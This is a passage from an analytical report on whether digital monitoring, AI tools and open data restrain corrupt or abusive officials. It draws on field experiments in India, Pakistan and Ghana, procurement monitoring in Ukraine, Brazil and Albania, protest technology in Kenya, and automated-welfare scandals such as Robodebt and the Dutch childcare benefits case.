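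Jharkhand had also cancelled many ration cards between 2016 and 2018 on the grounds that the holders did not exist. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that a sample survey for the same research found that close to 88 per cent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. A government that counts every cancelled card as a saving will report such wrongful cancellations as successes. For example, if a state cancels 100 cards worth 10 dollars a month each, and 88 belong to real households, it will announce monthly savings of 1,000 dollars. Only 120 dollars of this was leakage, and the other 880 dollars came from people entitled to the food.

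### Nurses in Rajasthan and doctors in Punjab

The Indian payment systems could automatically withhold money unless someone entered a name or scanned a fingerprint. Systems that only report misconduct depend much more on a supervisor who is willing and able to punish it.

In the Indian state of Rajasthan, a non-governmental organisation recorded whether government nurses came to work, and the local health administration agreed to punish the worst absentees. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, found that the scheme was very effective at first. But after a few months the administration began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which they didn't have to come in, and after eighteen months the scheme had no effect.

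The organisation was still recording attendance, so the problem lay with the people who were supposed to use the record. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that nurses' attendance was a low priority for the local health administration, and that supervisors with any discretion quickly undermine attendance incentives. (J-PAL is a research centre that runs field experiments on poverty.) Attendance did not bring in more patients even while it was better. A centre had fewer than one patient on average at any given time, compared with two or three about two years earlier.

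Supervisors who want to act may lack the power to do so. *How do accountability problems lead to maternal health inequities*, a review of research on Indian public health care, cites a study from the state of Karnataka in which managers had no authority to impose sanctions. The study also found that demands for money and political interference from above often derailed disciplinary cases.

An experiment in Pakistan's Punjab province, home to 100 million people, shows how political interference can limit a monitoring system. Inspectors were supposed to visit every rural clinic once a month, but in 2011 only 23 per cent of clinics received their visit, and doctors were present 24 per cent of the time. The government gave inspectors a smartphone app that recorded the place and time of each visit and required a photograph of the inspector with all the staff marked present. The results went directly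 to an online dashboard for senior officials.

In *Data and Policy Decisions*, Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2020) assigned the app by lottery to 18 of 35 districts and made unannounced visits to 850 clinics. After six months, inspectors in districts with the app had visited 52 per cent of clinics in the previous month, about twice as many as before. After a year the figure had fallen to 34 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in districts without the app, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, staff attendance did not clearly improve.

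Senior officials did respond to the data when the dashboard drew their attention to it. It marked a clinic in red if more than three of its seven staff were absent during an inspection. By comparing clinics on either side of this threshold, Callen and colleagues estimated that a red mark raised doctors' later attendance from 24 to 41 per cent. It made no difference to other staff. (The team's later article puts the gain for doctors at 27 points, not 18, so the exact size is uncertain.)

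*The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) investigates why better information did not have a larger effect. The researchers interviewed 34 of the 36 most senior district health officials and 116 of their deputies. Two-fifths said that a politician had interfered in the past year when they tried to discipline someone. Politicians can give out government posts as favours, which are especially valuable if the holder can draw the salary without turning up. Doctors who knew their local politician personally were 18 percentage points less likely to be at work.

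The app's effect seems to have varied with political competition. In the third of constituencies with the closest elections, monitoring raised doctors' attendance by an estimated 10 points, but the standard error was 6.3, so this may be chance. Among doctors in those constituencies who had no political connections, the gain was 27 points, with a standard error of 10.8. Red marks on the dashboard worked only for doctors without connections in highly competitive areas.

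These results are a direct but small test of whether constraints on politicians change what a technology does. All the constituencies were in one province, with the same courts and laws, so the comparison avoids many of the differences that confuse comparisons between countries. But the lottery assigned only the app, not the closeness of elections, and competitive areas may have differed in other ways. Doctors in those areas were more likely to come to work even without the app, so monitoring helped most where attendance was already better. This widened the gap between areas, as Toyama's amplification thesis predicts. Where competition was weak, monitoring appears to have achieved little, but the results give no sign that it did harm.

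### Tax collectors in Ghana

A tool that helps officials do their work can also help them extort money. Local governments in Ghana collect property tax, but only about a quarter of properties have an official address, and in an average district fewer than half of the bills are delivered. Most people who pay the tax give cash to the collector.

In *Technology and Tax Capacity*, Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022) worked with one large municipality to give some tax collectors, chosen at random, a tablet with a digital map of properties. Each collector had about 135 bills and six weeks to collect as much as possible. Those with tablets delivered 27 per cent more bills and collected 103 per cent more revenue than those without. That is 60 per cent more revenue per bill delivered (2.03 ÷ 1.27 = 1.60), so finding more houses cannot fully explain the increase. Dzansi and colleagues argue that collectors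 used the time they saved to learn which households were able and willing to pay, and then concentrated on those.

Collectors with tablets brought in about twice as much revenue as those without, but households in the areas with tablets also reported more bribery. The extra tax came mainly from richer households, while the extra bribes came mainly from poorer ones. The tablets could guide collectors to houses but could not record private payments at the door, so the monitoring did not detect bribes. A finance ministry that looked only at revenue would consider the tablets a complete success.

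The experiment was short and took place in one municipality, so the bribery might have declined as residents learned what they owed, or increased as more collectors got tablets. Either way, revenue is a poor measure of whether a technology restrains officials.

### What AI could add

None of these systems needed the kind of AI that governments are now buying. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that tax authorities already use AI to answer taxpayers' questions and to help auditors enforce the law. Governments in lower-income countries rely overwhelmingly on predictive AI, which uses past records to estimate things such as risk. The bank reports that developing countries name data as a main obstacle to using AI in their internal operations.

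AI can help most with the second step. The work programme had six million registered workers in the part of Bihar in the experiment, and no team of auditors could read all their records. Software could compare the records and list the most suspicious villages first. But it would depend on names that village officials typed in, and some of those officials were inventing workers. It also could not make health administrators care about absent nurses, or stop a politician from protecting a doctor.

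A government could try to avoid the last two steps by letting software stop suspicious payments automatically. The danger is that when most recipients are honest, even a small error rate affects a lot of them. Suppose that a programme has a million recipients, 2 per cent of them fake. The software flags 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the genuine recipients:

- fake recipients flagged: 20,000 × 0.9 = 18,000
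- genuine recipients flagged: 980,000 × 0.03 = 29,400

Although the software is right about 97 per cent of all recipients, about 62 per cent of those who lose their money would be genuine recipients. Having a person check each case before payment stops would prevent much of this harm, but it would again require officials who are willing and able to act. Countries with strong courts have made the same mistake with automated benefit decisions. The poor may have even less chance of getting their money back in a state where appeals take years.

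An evaluation of AI used against fraud therefore needs to measure both the money saved and how many of the blocked payments were genuine, which requires an independent survey of recipients like the one in Bihar. It should also run for more than a year, since both the nurses' scheme and the inspectors' app looked much better at six months than later.

### Who gains control

The programmes that gained from these technologies started with weak administration. Bihar's village councils lacked computers, and Ghana's tax collectors lacked addresses to work from. Technology can therefore check officials even where state capacity is low, and there may be more waste to remove in such places. Some capacity is still necessary, though. Bihar had to supply its councils with generators and data-entry staff. Muralidharan and colleagues note that Andhra Pradesh has a reputation for good administration and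 that its senior officials gave the smartcards a lot of attention.

Monitoring officials does not necessarily restrain their ruler, as in the earlier example of a president's office that tracks every payment. Bihar's reform also shifted control from district officials to the state government. Before the experiment, the state had told districts to refill village accounts whenever the balance fell below 100,000 rupees. District officials ignored the instruction because it would have reduced their power, and the state then used the new system to bypass them. They were probably protecting their own income, but officials can use the same delaying tactics against an illegal order.

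Control of the programme's money already gives the federal government great power over the states. In September 2012 it stopped releasing funds to Bihar because the state had not documented its spending properly, and normal payments resumed only in mid-December. The freeze was administrative and did not result from the new payment system. But a government could also freeze funds to punish a disobedient region and give the same reason.

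None of the experiments measured whether the government became harder to remove or resist. They all took place in countries that held competitive elections, so they cannot show what the same systems would do under an autocrat. Monitoring that reduces leakage might weaken an autocrat who keeps officials loyal by letting them steal. It might equally strengthen him by leaving him more money and giving him evidence of theft to use against disloyal officials.

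The effect of digital monitoring depends heavily on who besides officials can see the records. The Indian work programme publishes its workers' names and wages in a searchable public database, and the smartcard devices gave each recipient a printed receipt. A villager with a receipt can find out that she has been cheated even if every official above her would prefer to ignore it.

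## Citizens, auditors and journalists using technology against abuse

A villager who learns from a receipt that she has been cheated may be the only person who knows, and nobody has to act on her complaint. Technology outside the executive's control can give people like her information about misconduct and a way to coordinate with others.

Information restrains a government only if people can get the records, understand them and take them to someone who can penalize it, such as a court, an audit body or the voters. Acting together also depends on what people expect each other to do. Someone who is angry about a tax may stay at home if she expects ten people at a protest but go if she expects ten thousand, because the police can't arrest everyone. She needs to know that others are angry and that they are going. She also needs a channel that the government has not blocked and cannot use to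 find her afterwards.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

The best evidence on information comes from the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary browsing and video. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019) used Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to compare regions of the same country that got 3G at different times. Over the decade, 39 per cent of the people in an average region gained coverage. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent, so a region that went from no coverage to full coverage would have lost about 6 points.

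Richer or angrier regions might have got 3G sooner, so Guriev and colleagues also used lightning, which damages phone equipment and slows the spread of networks for reasons unrelated to politics. In poorer countries, where lightning matters most, the estimated fall in approval was about two and a half times as large with this method. Confidence in the local police did not change, which makes sense if people judge the police by what they see in the street. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts, did not lower approval.

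The effect differed greatly between countries, but it did not simply get better or worse with the quality of their institutions.

| Traditional media | Internet | Effect of 3G on approval of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively free | Uncensored | Small fall on average |
| Under government control | Uncensored | Largest fall |
| Under government control | Censored | None |

Mobile internet therefore hurt governments most where the press was weak, which is the opposite of what a rule that technology entrenches rulers under weak institutions would predict. It stopped hurting them once they censored the internet as well. 3G increased internet access at home in both kinds of country, so the difference probably comes from what people could read. As with German radio, control of the particular channel mattered more than the general condition of the institutions. (In autocracies that received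 Huawei equipment, internet filtering increased, so a new network can arrive together with the means to cancel its effect on opinion.)

People in the censored countries may hide their opinions from interviewers. If new internet users also learned to be more careful, an actual fall in approval would not appear in the surveys.

In the eight least corrupt countries, among them Denmark, Japan and the United Kingdom, 3G raised approval of the government, presumably because voters learned that other governments were worse than their own. The gain disappears when the United States, the 14th least corrupt country on the same index, is added to the group.

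3G also made public opinion follow the facts more closely. In regions with full coverage, a one standard deviation increase in reported corruption incidents lowered the share of people who thought the government was clean by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 21.5 per cent. In regions without coverage, the share fell by 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. The link was much stronger in countries with relatively little corruption, where each scandal was bigger news. People in very corrupt countries already assumed the worst, so they learned little from one more scandal.

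Citizens can lose confidence in a government without restraining it. Guriev and colleagues could examine the effect on voting only in Europe, where they studied 102 elections in 33 democracies. The spread of 3G over the decade reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Populists also lost votes when they were the ones governing. But a party that wins by attacking the establishment may then weaken courts and auditors, so voting out one government could make the next one harder to hold to account.

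### Phones and protest in Africa

Manacorda and Tesei (2019), in *Liberation Technology*, studied whether phones help people coordinate. They divided Africa into 10,409 squares about 55 kilometres wide and matched phone coverage, most of it 2G, with protests from 1998 to 2012. They used data on lightning to separate the effect of phones from the effect of growing cities.

Phones had no effect on protest on average or in good years. But when a country's economic growth fell by 4 points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none, depending on which of three protest databases was used. The result is fairly robust, but it loses statistical significance in two of the three databases when the calculation also allows a downturn's effect to vary with local population, weather and wealth.

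Survey data suggest that when the share of fellow citizens who protest rises by 10 percentage points, a person's own chance of protesting rises by about 6.5 points. If a rise in food prices directly brings out 1 per cent of the population, those people draw out another 0.65 per cent, who draw out 0.42 per cent, and so on until the total approaches 2.9 per cent. Phones spread news of the price rise and strengthen this chain reaction. Microeconomic Insights' *Liberation Technology*, a summary by the same two economists, attributes about half of the effect of phones to each.

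The effect was larger in autocracies than in democracies, and larger where the state controlled traditional media. Manacorda and Tesei suggest that phones matter more where people cannot express dissent by voting. The estimates for autocracies were also more precise, but, as with Huawei's equipment, this does not directly test whether the effects differ.

These results are more consistent with the 3G study than they first appear. Guriev and colleagues argue that 2G helped a minority who already wanted political news and could organise by text message, and that changing the majority's opinion required 3G.

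Both technologies spread before most governments had learned to use them for control. According to the summary, rulers allowed phone networks because they brought economic gains, although they also brought unrest. The same networks now carry location data and deliver spyware, and facial recognition can identify people who gathered in response to a text message. The African estimate is therefore weak evidence of how phones affect protest in an autocracy today.

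### From alert to sanction in Ukraine

Specialised tools search official records for particular abuses, whereas general networks carry whatever people choose to post. In one of the most ambitious examples, Transparency International Ukraine's DOZORRO monitors ProZorro, the Ukrainian state's electronic procurement system.

A suspicious tender goes through several hands before anyone suffers a penalty:

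1. A public buyer posts the tender on ProZorro. Once the bidding ends, anyone can see the bids, the documents and the contract.
2. Software flags the tender, for instance because the buyer rejected the cheapest bids. DOZORRO's machine learning program learned from tenders that procurement experts had already judged.
3. An analyst or a local activist reads the documents. If the suspicion holds up, she writes to the buyer or to the authorities.
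4. The State Audit Service can tell the buyer to correct the violation. A losing bidder, though not an ordinary citizen, can appeal to the Antimonopoly Committee. Suspected crimes go to the police or, in major cases, to the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU).
5. A separate prosecutor's office, SAPO, takes the Bureau's cases to a special anti-corruption court.

AI helps with the second step and the citizens' groups help with the third, but neither has any power over the last two. The State Audit Service is part of the executive, so many alerts go to a body that answers to the government it is checking.

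Outside analysis can also follow a criminal case, as it did at the National Cancer Institute. NABU and SAPO accused six people of misappropriating over 231 million hryvnias meant for medical equipment in 2021 and 2022. DOZORRO's analysts then searched the institute's purchases for those the scheme might have involved, according to TI Ukraine's *NABU and SAPO Uncover Embezzlement Scheme Involving UAH 231 Million*. The institute had announced 717 tenders in those two years and signed 668 contracts. Open data let outsiders look for the contracts behind the case, which helps the public follow it, but this is not an example of software detecting corruption.

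The large savings that ProZorro's supporters often quote deserve little weight, because the usual method subtracts the contract price from the price the buyer said it expected to pay. If a hospital expects to pay 100 for a scanner that sells elsewhere for 80 and then signs a contract for 90, the system records a saving of 10 even though the hospital has overpaid by 10. An official who wants to look thrifty, or to leave room for a kickback, can raise the expected price. A sound evaluation would compare what public buyers paid for the same goods before and after the reform, and check that quality had not fallen.

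Some of the worst abuses also happen outside the open system. In January 2023 the journalist Yurii Nikolov published a secret defence ministry contract that priced eggs at 17 hryvnias each, more than twice what they cost in Kyiv's shops. No program could have flagged the contract because the ministry had never published it. Parliament later required the ministry to disclose the prices of food and other non-lethal supplies.

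The fifth step nearly failed altogether in July 2025, when parliament put NABU and SAPO under the control of the prosecutor general, a political appointee. Thousands of people protested during wartime, European governments objected, and parliament restored the two bodies' independence nine days later. The protesters, who had organised largely online, helped protect the institutions that their procurement data depended on. Acemoglu and colleagues found similar feedback in Atlantic trade.

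### Brazil's audit court

Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) is an audit body attached to Congress. Its Alice program scans tender notices on the federal purchasing portal every day and emails auditors about possible irregularities, such as a requirement that only one firm could meet. Because the alerts arrive while bidding is still open, the auditors can act before the government spends any money.

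The path from this alert to a sanction is much shorter than Ukraine's. An auditor checks the notice and asks the buyer to explain it. If the explanation is poor, the court itself can suspend the tender, and it can later fine officials and bar dishonest firms from federal tenders for up to five years. Criminal charges must still go through prosecutors and the ordinary courts. If the government has already signed the contract, the constitution gives Congress the first chance to stop it.

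The Comptroller General's office, which first developed Alice, belongs to the executive and reports to the president, so it has a reason to ignore alerts about the president's allies. The audit court has less reason to do so, although politicians choose most of its nine members. In 2015 the court advised Congress to reject President Dilma Rousseff's accounts, and accusations about the same accounting practices led to her removal the next year. Her supporters regard her removal as a political abuse of audit.

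Claims about savings need the same care as in Ukraine. Officials tend to cite the total value of tenders they suspended or cancelled after an alert. If a ministry withdraws a tender worth 100 million reais, corrects the notice and buys the same goods for 95 million, the public has saved 5 million, and a savings figure based on the tender's full value would be twenty times too high.

Outsiders have trouble checking how well such programs work. *Bots against corruption* (2023), Fernanda Odilla's study of 31 Brazilian anti-corruption tools, found that most of the government's machine learning tools lacked transparency, while citizens' own projects struggled to get open data. Officials may have a good reason to keep some rules secret, because a corrupt buyer who knows them can write a notice that avoids them. But unless the court publishes its old alerts and what became of them, outsiders can't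 tell how many were right, or whether auditors ignored the ones about powerful people.

### Albania's AI minister

In January 2025 Albania's National Agency for the Information Society launched a chatbot called Diella. That September Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it the title of minister and responsibility for public procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

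Three months later, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, acted against AKSHI, the agency that had built Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported measures against eight people, including AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy. Prosecutors are investigating 19 of the agency's tenders, together worth up to about €59 million. They allege that officials chose the winners in advance and inflated the prices, and that a criminal group used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

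In July 2026 French police arrested Ermal Beqiraj, one of the two businessmen at the centre of the case, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant. Albanian police caught the other, Ergys Agasi, in August. By 12 October the former head of the intelligence service was under house arrest over her links with Agasi, and Karçanaj had to report to prosecutors twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*.

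None of this proves that Diella itself is corrupt. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), relying on reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. In mid-August prosecutors had charged the agency's two leaders and two company owners but had not yet indicted them. An appeals court has also overturned part of SPAK's seizures of assets, which had exceeded €40 million. (In a separate dispute, the actor Anila Bisha is suing the government over the use of her face and voice for the avatar. She wants €1 million, DW reported, and the government denies misusing her likeness.)

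Rama was still defending the project in September 2026, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). But as of that August, almost a year after Diella's appointment, the government had not explained in detail how Diella would oversee tenders.

Even a working Diella would have had trouble detecting the abuses that prosecutors describe, because threats don't appear in the bids it would score. The procurement record would show only that a firm had withdrawn its appeal. A dozen withdrawn appeals from one firm would be a good clue, but AKSHI, the agency accused of rigging the tenders, would have been running the program that flagged them. Some of AKSHI's tenders were also state secrets, so outside groups could not have checked them with their own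 software.

In Albania, prosecutors rather than technology have restrained officials so far. SPAK also indicted Rama's deputy, Belinda Balluku, in December 2025 on suspicion of interfering in contract awards, and the case set off street protests that turned violent, according to Reuters' *The probe into corruption at the heart of Albania's government* (2026).

### Chatbots and tax protests in Kenya

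In 2024 Kenya's government proposed new taxes in a long and technical finance bill. A software developer, Kelvin Onkundi, built Finance Bill GPT, a chatbot that answered questions about the bill in plain language. Another tool, Corrupt Politicians GPT, listed scandals involving any politician a user asked about. People used these tools for information, but coordinated mostly through social media and messaging apps.

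On 25 June protesters broke into parliament after it passed the bill, and police shot at the crowd. The next day President William Ruto refused to sign the bill, and in July he dismissed almost his whole cabinet. No one can say how much the chatbots contributed. Millions of people saw videos about the bill that had nothing to do with AI, and they would have faced higher prices for bread and cooking oil whether or not a chatbot explained why. The economy was growing by nearly 5 per cent a year at the time, so people can have reason to use their phones in this way even without a recession.

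The state responded severely. Kenya's national human rights commission counted at least 60 deaths, and by the end of the year it had recorded 82 abductions. Many of those abducted had criticized the government online. Internet access dropped sharply on the day protesters entered parliament, and the main phone company blamed undersea cables. In December parliament passed another law that brought back some of the taxes.

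People who build such tools are also at risk. In May 2025 police arrested Rose Njeri, a developer whose website helped people email objections to that year's finance bill to a parliamentary committee. Prosecutors charged her with interfering with a computer system. A magistrate threw out the case three weeks later because the charge described no offence. The court protected Njeri, but only after she had spent a weekend in a cell, which may be enough to discourage other developers.

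### Four conditions

The four cases differ less in their software than in the conditions around it. The table gives rough judgements.

| | Open data | Technical skill outside the executive | Legal protection for users | Body able to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ukraine** | Good for civilian purchases, poorer for defence | Strong, in citizens' groups | Moderate | Yes, though parliament briefly removed its independence |
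| **Brazil** | Good for tenders, poor for the alerts | Strong, mainly in the audit court | Good for auditors | Yes, the audit court itself |
| **Albania** | Partial, with some tenders secret | Little part in Diella | Poor for bidders, if the allegations are true | Yes, SPAK |
| **Kenya** | Good for the bill | Strong, among young developers | Poor | Weak when police are the abusers |

Albania lacked most of the first three conditions, but officials there still face charges. Kenya had the first two, and its citizens forced the president to drop a tax bill, but few police officers have faced trial over the deaths. A body that can punish therefore seems to matter most for holding officials personally liable, while data and skill can be enough to stop a policy if many people are willing to take risks. All four cases are famous, and failures that nobody wrote about would probably look different.

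The conditions also depend on each other. Skilled outsiders need access to contracts before they can analyse them, and they will stop if they expect to go to jail for it. They also need money. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, an overview for the Carnegie Endowment, call work in this field "diverse, fragmented, and boutique", and find that projects led by governments or technology companies tend to have more resources than those led by citizens' groups. AI could narrow this gap, since one developer with a language model can now read a finance bill or a thousand contracts in an afternoon, but it can't make secret contracts public or protect the developer from being jailed.

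The four countries all fall between closed dictatorships and the world's strongest democracies, so a general index of institutions would not distinguish them well. An analyst could learn more about whether AI will help outsiders in a given country by checking what happened to the last person there who published an embarrassing government contract.

### Who questions the machine

Outsiders also need a public willing to doubt an official system's output. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared average attitudes to AI in 47 countries, using a survey of 48,340 people. The less democratic the country, the more its people accepted AI, considered it trustworthy and said they trusted it.

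Much of this pattern reflects other differences between the countries. Each extra point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 0.133 points less acceptance, but only 0.046 points less after adjusting for age, education, income and familiarity with AI. The estimate for trust itself shrank from 0.179 to 0.044, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. With 47 countries and eleven explanatory variables, none of the adjusted figures is very reliable. The pattern did remain when China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were excluded, and when democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, were used.

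Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque decisions may demand fewer explanations from a machine. If so, citizens may be least likely to challenge automated decisions in the countries where officials are most likely to abuse them. A promise of an incorruptible minister would also meet less resistance there.

But the survey asked about AI in general, not about AI used by the police or a tax office. Someone in a corrupt state might reasonably prefer a program to an official who wants a bribe, and trust in AI could also make people more willing to use a chatbot that explains a tax bill. A better test would show people in several countries the same wrongful decision, made by a program in some cases and by an official in others, and measure how many appeal.

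## Automated abuses in countries with strong institutions

Australia and the Netherlands have independent courts, a free press and competitive elections. Yet both governments used automated systems to demand money from families who owed little or nothing, and continued for years after being warned. Strong institutions may prevent most such abuses, or they may mainly shorten the ones that happen. A forecaster needs to know which, because if institutions only shorten abuses, people will still be harmed whenever a government adopts a bad system.

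### Robodebt

Australians on welfare benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit fell as they earned more. In 2015 the government began to check these reports against annual income figures from the tax office, and from 2016 a computer did most of the work. The public called the scheme Robodebt. It was simple automation, with no machine learning:

1. The program took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights.
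2. It compared this average with what the person had reported.
3. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference, often with payslips that were several years old.
4. If the person couldn't, the program treated the average as real income and calculated a debt.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would calculate that she had failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, which people on benefits seldom have.

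The government raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. A royal commission later heard from families whose relatives had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many complaints. That March Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so the question did not reach the higher courts, and it kept issuing debts. It stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato, with help from a legal aid office, had challenged her debt in the Federal Court that year. A week later the court declared her debt unlawful.

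In 2020 the government promised to repay about A$720 million. A class action added A$112 million in compensation the next year. The royal commission then uncovered more about what officials had known, which led to a further claim, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Compensation, excluding refunds, comes to about A$1,350 per person.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

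The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and can reclaim it later. From 2013 it used a machine learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications, but the model's output did not include reasons for the scores.

The model did so much damage because an older rule let the tax office reclaim the whole year's allowance if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. For example, a family that received €10,000 and paid €800 of its own €1,000 share might have to return all €10,000. Officials also labelled many parents deliberate fraudsters and refused to let them repay in instalments. In some investigations, they stopped the allowance for every customer of a suspect childcare agency, which did not require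 a model. Many of the victims came from immigrant families.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote a memo saying that the office had acted unlawfully in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors shelved it. That August, the national ombudsman criticized the office's treatment of about 230 families, and two journalists and two members of parliament kept asking questions.

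For years, the courts did not help. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 and later accepted that it had done so for too long. Carter and Carter's results on Huawei equipment suggested that the rule of law protects people better than elections do, but that protection depends on judges willing to overrule officials. Elections did little to help either. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a damning parliamentary inquiry, and two months later voters again made the prime minister's party the largest.

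The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents and was still settling claims for their further losses.

### Two systems that courts stopped

In 2014 a Dutch law allowed public bodies to combine records on taxes, benefits, housing and debts to flag people who might be committing fraud. The system, called SyRI, ran in only a few neighbourhoods, most of them poor. Civil society groups sued in 2018, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life. The government had refused to disclose how the model worked, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check it. The government did not appeal, but in 2024 parliament passed a broader law on sharing and analysing data to fight crime, which its opponents call "Super SyRI".

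Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, went to court to challenge South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, which had begun in 2017. He believed the cameras had scanned him once while he was shopping and once at a protest. The High Court ruled for the police in 2019, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in August 2020. It found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, that the force's data protection assessment was flawed, and that the force had not properly checked the software for racial or sex bias.

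The court did not object to facial recognition itself, and the police resumed using it in 2022 after writing new rules. British forces scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before. In January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. The ruling gave people who had objected to the lack of rules most of what they wanted, but it only delayed the spread of the scanning that others had opposed.

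| | Start | First warning | Halt | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | July 2015 | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019, during a court case | Refunds, then A$587 million in compensation |
| **Dutch childcare benefits** | 2013, when the risk model began | March 2017, from a tax office lawyer | October 2019, when the highest administrative court dropped the rule | At least €30,000 per recognised victim |
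| **SyRI** | 2014 | 2014, from the data protection authority | February 2020, by court ruling | End of the system, no compensation |
| **Police cameras in South Wales** | 2017 | 2018, from civil liberties groups | August 2020, by court ruling | New rules, no compensation |

The abuses lasted between three and six and a half years, longer than the roughly two years Costa Rica's institutions took to close the president's data unit. Successful lawsuits did not end the abuses especially quickly, since SyRI lasted longer than Robodebt. SyRI did less harm mainly because the authorities used it in so few places.

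These cases suggest that strong institutions shorten abuses and sometimes compensate the victims. They cannot show how often institutions prevent abuse, because when a government lawyer blocks a system at the planning stage, there is no scandal to study. A fair test would count how many of all the automated systems that ministers proposed in several countries never went ahead. It would also need to include autocracies, where a scheme like Robodebt might last indefinitely without anyone outside the government learning that its calculations were wrong.

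### Whether digital governments hide their failures

Published failures may also be a poor guide to which governments fail most. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that digitally capable governments can become better at keeping failures quiet. The title refers to imperial China, where ministers and court officials who controlled which reports reached the emperor could largely govern in his place. Niu expects a similar effect from software that ranks and summarises records and drafts decisions. A minister still signs the decisions, but sees only the evidence and options the software has selected. Officials may then deal with complaints inside the administration, so fewer become public.

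Niu tested part of this argument using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The UN's Online Service Index, which runs from 0 to 1, measured how far each government had moved its services online. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, recorded any incident in the country that year. The analysis compared each country with itself over time and used the previous year's index score.

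A recorded incident was less likely when a country offered more online services. The estimate was −1.004, meaning that a rise of 0.1 in the online services index was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance of an incident. The number of incidents per inhabitant did not change detectably. An alternative model based on odds gave an estimate of −6.337, but it could use only six countries because the other four had recorded incidents either every year or never.

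The table gives both estimates as the effect of a 0.1 rise in the index. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors, with a wider margin than usual because there are so few countries.

| Outcome | Countries | Observations | Effect of a 0.1 rise | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any recorded incident | 10 | 80 | −10 points | −21 to +1 points |
| Odds of any recorded incident | 6 | 48 | −47 per cent | −77 to +20 per cent |

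Both ranges include zero. Niu reports the six-country estimate as significant at the 5 per cent level, but it only just passes, and it fails once the calculation accounts for the small sample.

The data also contain less information than 80 observations suggest, because the UN publishes its index every two years and so at most about half of the yearly scores are new readings. The model also assumes that incidents rose in a straight line over time, although chatbots caused a sudden increase in AI use from late 2022.

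The incident database poses a bigger problem because it includes failures by private companies. Moving tax forms online has no obvious effect on whether journalists hear about a self-driving car crash. The database also relies heavily on English-language news. In a separate comparison, Niu found that recorded incidents were about 30 points less likely in "coordinated" market economies, such as Germany's, than in "liberal" ones, such as Britain's and America's. Most of the liberal economies are English-speaking, so the gap could come from where the database's contributors look for news.

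Niu calls the analysis a plausibility probe and accepts that fewer recorded failures may mean fewer actual failures. The argument therefore rests more on its examples, chiefly Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, which Niu describes as harm that built up for a long time with little public attention. This is accurate for the Dutch case, where most victims suffered for years before the press took an interest. It fits Robodebt badly, because newspapers reported on the scheme within months of its automation and the government kept it going for almost three more years. Australians could see the failure, but for a long time nobody forced the government to stop.

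### Merging federal records in the United States

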